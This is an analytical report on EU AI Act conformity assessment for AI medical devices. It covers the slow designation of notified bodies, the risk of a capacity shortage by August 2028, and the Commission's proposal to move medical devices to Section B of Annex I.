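The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported in March that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. More states may have acted since then. The list is also an indirect measure, because the contact point is a market surveillance authority and has no role in designating notified bodies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, keeps an overview of the authorities that member states have named, updated in June 2026.

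Ireland is one of the states that have chosen their notifying authorities. According to Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update*, it gave the role to several bodies instead of one. That can keep medical expertise close to the decision, but it also means that Belgium's question about who coordinates a joint application needs a practical answer.

The delays affect notified bodies more than manufacturers, because a notified body has to apply in its own country, while a manufacturer can choose a notified body anywhere in the EU. A German company, for example, could use BSI's Dutch notified body if the Dutch authorities designated it first. Article 28(9) might help by making the existing medical device authority responsible by default, but that default applies only to the combined procedure, which the MDR may not offer.

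As of early December 2026, no member state appears to have designated a medical device body under the AI Act, although the evidence is indirect. Team-NB wrote in May 2026, after the political agreement on the Omnibus, that designation could begin only once implementing acts were in place at EU and national level, perhaps in early 2027. It also conceded that its members might need an entirely new designation, which it had spent more than three years trying to avoid. The Omnibus has since put the Annex XIV codes into law, which leaves much of the remaining work to the member states.

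## Whether there will be enough notified bodies, and whether the system should change

Notified bodies and manufacturers warn that too few bodies will be ready when the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to medical devices in August 2028. This risk comes more from late designation and unclear law than from a shortage of people who can review medical AI. A reform now before Parliament and the Council would take medical devices out of the Act's direct requirements, which could change the problem entirely.

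### The argument for a shortage

Designation of notified bodies under the AI Act is late because many member states have been slow to pass the necessary laws and name authorities. Once the authorities are named, designation itself takes a long time. Manufacturers cannot complete the single assessment until a body is authorised, and the assessment also takes time. Most harmonised standards are still missing, which slows each assessment.

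In April 2025, when the rules were still due to apply from August 2027, Team-NB said it doubted that every member state would have its laws and authorities ready on time. It warned of backlogs and a possible "major disruption" of the market for medical software. In October, according to Taylor (2025) in *Euro Roundup*, the association told the Commission that a lack of notified bodies would delay new products and "massively hinder" the application of the Act.

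The extra year granted by the AI Omnibus did not reassure Team-NB. In May 2026, the association complained that legislators had left almost two years largely unused. It predicted bottlenecks towards the end of the period and a "failed implementation" of the Act for medical devices, because designation procedures might not start before early 2027.

Manufacturers reached a similar conclusion. In *Simplification* (2025), a position paper published in October, the German medical technology association BVMed described the AI Act's regulatory system as not yet operational. It asked for at least 24 more months, warning that many established devices could otherwise disappear from the EU market, but the Omnibus gave manufacturers 12.

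### How far the evidence supports it

The late start leaves little time. If designation procedures open in February 2027, there will be about 18 months until August 2028 for both the designations and the first assessments. A body that needed a year for its designation would have about six months left to assess its clients' products. A body that applied on the last permitted day, 28 January 2028, would have about six months for the designation alone.

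The history of the MDR suggests that designation can be slow. The EU adopted the MDR in April 2017, and it took effect in May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. Even then, very few bodies had been designated, which delayed certification, according to the explanatory memorandum of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). By December 2025 there were 51 bodies for the MDR and 19 for the IVDR. The Commission's evaluation found that a "fragmented and lengthy designation process" reduces capacity.

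The comparison is imperfect because the MDR required every notified body to qualify again under stricter rules, while an existing medical device body that applies under the AI Act can reuse much of its file. Its designation should therefore be quicker if the authority accepts that evidence.

The MDR's delays will also increase competition for notified bodies, a problem the warnings mostly leave out. Because certification took so long, the legislature repeatedly extended the transitional periods for older devices. Depending on the risk class, these now end on 31 December 2027 or 2028 under the MDR, and on 31 December 2027, 2028 or 2029 under the IVDR. The AI rules will start amid these deadlines, so manufacturers of older devices will compete for notified bodies with manufacturers of new AI products, sometimes for the same software reviewers. Diagnostics are more exposed because they have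 only 19 notified bodies, so a delay at two or three would matter a great deal.

Missing standards will add to notified bodies' work. Without a standard that sets out a recognised method to check against, a notified body has to decide for itself whether, say, the manufacturer's way of testing the nodule software for bias is good enough, and another body might decide differently. The only harmonised standard published by October 2026 covers quality management and does not help with data, logging or human oversight.

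In April 2025, Team-NB wrote that the lack of standards might be surmountable, because assessors can refer to the state of the art, but that it would cause compliance problems and costs. By October, according to Taylor, it also expected developers to struggle to submit complete applications in an unclear legal environment, which would mean more questions and further rounds of review.

Access to data could be another bottleneck. To run its own test of the nodule software, a notified body needs well-documented scans that the manufacturer has not already used. Team-NB hoped that the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health data, would eventually help, but did not expect it to be fully in place when the high-risk rules began to apply. Even inspecting the manufacturer's scans requires secure access and a data protection agreement, which Team-NB feared might be too demanding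 for both sides.

### Who could do the work in August 2028

Much of the necessary expertise already exists. According to BVMed, almost all of the 51 MDR notified bodies hold the codes for medical software or for hardware that contains it, and some of the software they assess is AI. Team-NB expected a "smooth building of capacities" and thought the main difficulties would be administrative and legal. This is compatible with its warnings, because its members may know how to assess an AI medical device and still lack the legal power to do so.

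The number of available bodies therefore depends heavily on how long the existing power under Article 43(3) lasts. If a body can use that power while its application for designation is pending, most of the 51 could be available in August 2028, provided they apply on time and their authorities accept the competence of their staff. If only designated bodies may act, very few could be available. A short amendment confirming that applicants may continue until they receive a decision would remove much of the risk of a shortage and would be far quicker than training new assessors.

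It would not remove all of it, because the number of bodies is only a rough measure of capacity. A software code does not show how many AI specialists a body employs or how many files they can review in a year. Specialists are expensive, and Taylor reported that Team-NB had asked officials to consider compensating notified bodies for their rising costs. Team-NB's members would benefit directly from such payments and from lighter qualification requirements, so its cost estimates deserve some caution. The warning about designation is easier to check, and the member states' slow progress supports it.

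The grace period for products already on the market should reduce initial demand for notified bodies. It also weakens BVMed's warning about disappearing devices, which predates the Omnibus's more generous terms. But if manufacturers rush to launch new versions before August 2028, some of the work will still reach notified bodies, only earlier.

Delays in late 2028 for new or heavily redesigned AI devices are much more likely than a general collapse, which looks unlikely. Delays are especially likely for diagnostics and for clients of notified bodies in countries that were slow to set up their authorities. Those clients could switch to a body elsewhere in the EU, but they may face delays there too if many others do the same.

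### The proposal to move medical devices to Section B

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a wide-ranging reform of the MDR and IVDR. Part of it would move both laws from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. Article 43(3) would then no longer make Articles 8 to 15 part of the medical device assessment.

The nodule software would still go through one conformity assessment, and a notified body would still examine its software and clinical evidence. The notified body would check only those AI-specific requirements that the EU had written into the MDR. It would also lose the express right to inspect training data, which BSI fought to keep in the Omnibus, unless the EU added an equivalent to the MDR. Notified bodies would not need AI Act designation for this work, so the shortage of designated bodies would no longer be a problem for medical devices.

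The Commission's summary of the changes lists an explicit cybersecurity requirement for both laws. It also lists a rule that notified bodies and manufacturers should, where appropriate, agree in advance on a plan for later changes to a device. That rule would give regular updates of AI software a firmer legal basis than the MDCG's non-binding interpretation does now. The summary contains no counterpart to the AI Act's rules on training data, logging or human oversight.

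Machinery has already made the same move, under the AI Omnibus, but on clearer terms.

| | Medical devices now | Medical devices under the proposal | Machinery since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section of Annex I | A | B | B |
| Do Articles 8 to 15 apply directly? | Yes, from 2 August 2028 | No | No |
| Source of the AI requirements | AI Act | MDR and IVDR, once amended | Machinery rules, once amended |
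| Date by which they must apply | 2 August 2028 | None in the Commission's summary | 2 August 2028 |
| Do notified bodies need AI Act designation? | Yes | No | No |

Machinery has a deadline for equivalent rules, which should keep any gap in protection short. Without a similar deadline, medical devices could leave the AI Act's direct requirements years before equivalent rules existed. Machinery is also a weaker precedent because Parliament and the Council chose not to move medical devices in the same law that moved machinery.

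### Lower classes would shrink the AI Act's reach as well

The reform would also put some software in lower risk classes. Software moved from class IIb to class IIa would keep its high-risk status, but software moved from class IIa to ordinary class I would no longer need a notified body or count as high-risk. The new class boundaries could therefore reduce the number of high-risk AI devices even if Parliament and the Council rejected the move to Section B. The size of the reduction would depend on the final wording of the classification rules. Sterile diagnostic tests in class A would also no longer need a notified body.

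Devices that stayed in the middle classes (IIa and IIb, or B and C for diagnostics) would get lighter checks. The notified body would examine the technical documentation of one representative device for a group, a category or the manufacturer's entire portfolio. If medical devices stayed in Section A, the AI part of the assessment would presumably follow the same sampling, so the notified body might examine the training data of only one of a company's ten AI products.

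The Commission also wants to drop the five-year limit on certificates, allow remote audits and reduce surveillance audits to one every two years where there are no safety concerns. Whatever happens to the AI Act, these changes would partly relieve the capacity problem by freeing up reviewers' time. But the time would be saved by checking less, which the testing companies object to.

### The case for moving and the case against

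The argument for the move is that medical devices already have a demanding law of their own. BVMed regards the MDR as the more specific law, which should take precedence where it overlaps with the AI Act. BVMed also considered it unclear how companies could test high-risk AI on patients before approval. The MDR allows doctors to use an unapproved device on patients in a clinical investigation to find out whether it works, but the AI Act has no such category. A conflict like this is a better reason for reform than overlapping paperwork, which a single technical file already reduces.

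However, in its 2025 paper, BVMed supported an earlier idea from the European Parliament rather than a move to Section B. Under that idea, the MDR would take precedence, but AI requirements it does not cover would still apply. The Commission's new power to limit duplicate requirements by delegated act comes fairly close to that. It would make sense to see how the Commission uses that power before abandoning the approach.

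Cost is the Commission's other main argument. About 90% of the industry's companies are small or medium-sized, and most of those have fewer than 50 employees. The Commission estimated that its simplification measures would save more than €3 billion a year. *Simplification et réduction de la charge que représentent les règles*, the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, gives the figure as €3.3 billion, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs. These totals cover the whole reform and do not show what the move to Section B would save. The Commission carried out no impact assessment, partly because it saw no viable alternatives to its simplification measures, but the legislature chose an alternative for AI in the Omnibus a few months later.

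Some clinicians want faster approvals too. The European Association for Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) supports strict device rules but finds software certification too complex, slow and expensive. It asked the legislature to improve the capacity of notified bodies. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that conference speakers also called for a simpler framework for AI in healthcare products.

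The TÜV-Verband opposes the move. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, published in September 2026, it accused supporters of using the fight against bureaucracy as a pretext for removing AI safety rules. It pointed out that Parliament and the Council had agreed only in May to keep medical devices fully within the AI Act. It had also criticised the wider reform in *Medizinprodukte*, a July press release, where it said the Commission was giving up the precautionary principle and objected to the loss of most unannounced audits.

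Team-NB was less worried about the choice between the two sections. It wrote in May that the choice makes no difference to what developers must do, because under Section B the AI requirements would have moved into the MDR's and IVDR's general safety and performance requirements, which every device has to meet. This is right only if the transfer is complete and happens before the AI Act's own requirements stop applying. If the EU moves the laws first and writes the replacement rules later, or copies only some of them, a manufacturer could sell new nodule software without having to document where its training scans came from, even though the MDR would still require clinical evidence that the software works.

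On balance, the move is defensible only with a deadline and a list of the requirements to transfer, as for machinery. A device-specific law could fit AI rules to clinical practice better than a general one. But the AI Act's rules on data fill a gap that the legislature identified in the medical device rules, and the Commission's savings estimate does not show that the gap has closed.

Both sides have money at stake. The TÜV-Verband represents companies that sell audits, and BVMed represents companies that pay for them. Patients and consumers have been heard much less. Of the 427 contributions to the Commission's call for evidence in autumn 2025, companies and business associations sent 260, or 61%. Notified bodies sent five and consumer organisations one, although 36 came from non-governmental organisations and 37 from individual EU citizens.

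### Where the reform stood in early December 2026

The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and adopted its position, according to *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* in the German pharmacy journal Pharmazeutische Zeitung. That day, the TÜV-Verband said the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety, and warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks. The warning suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B in some form. Industry had been more optimistic since the summer, when Pharma Deutschland welcomed many improvements in the committee's draft report (*Medizinprodukte-Verordnung*, 2026).

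Parliament has not yet adopted the committee's position. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced a parliamentary vote for December, but that may have meant the committee vote. Parliament and the Council also have to agree on a common text before anything changes. The Council's last settled decision is the Omnibus, which left medical devices in Section A. Several governments, including those of Germany, France and Ireland, called for changes to the MDR and IVDR as early as 2024, but their joint paper shows support for reform in general, not necessarily for leaving the AI Act's direct requirements.

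Uncertainty about the reform could reduce capacity. In 2027, notified bodies will have to decide whether to hire AI specialists and pay for an AI Act designation that they may never need for medical devices. A body that waits saves money if the reform passes in time. If the reform fails or comes into force after August 2028, that body may have missed the application deadline, and its clients will still need the single assessment.
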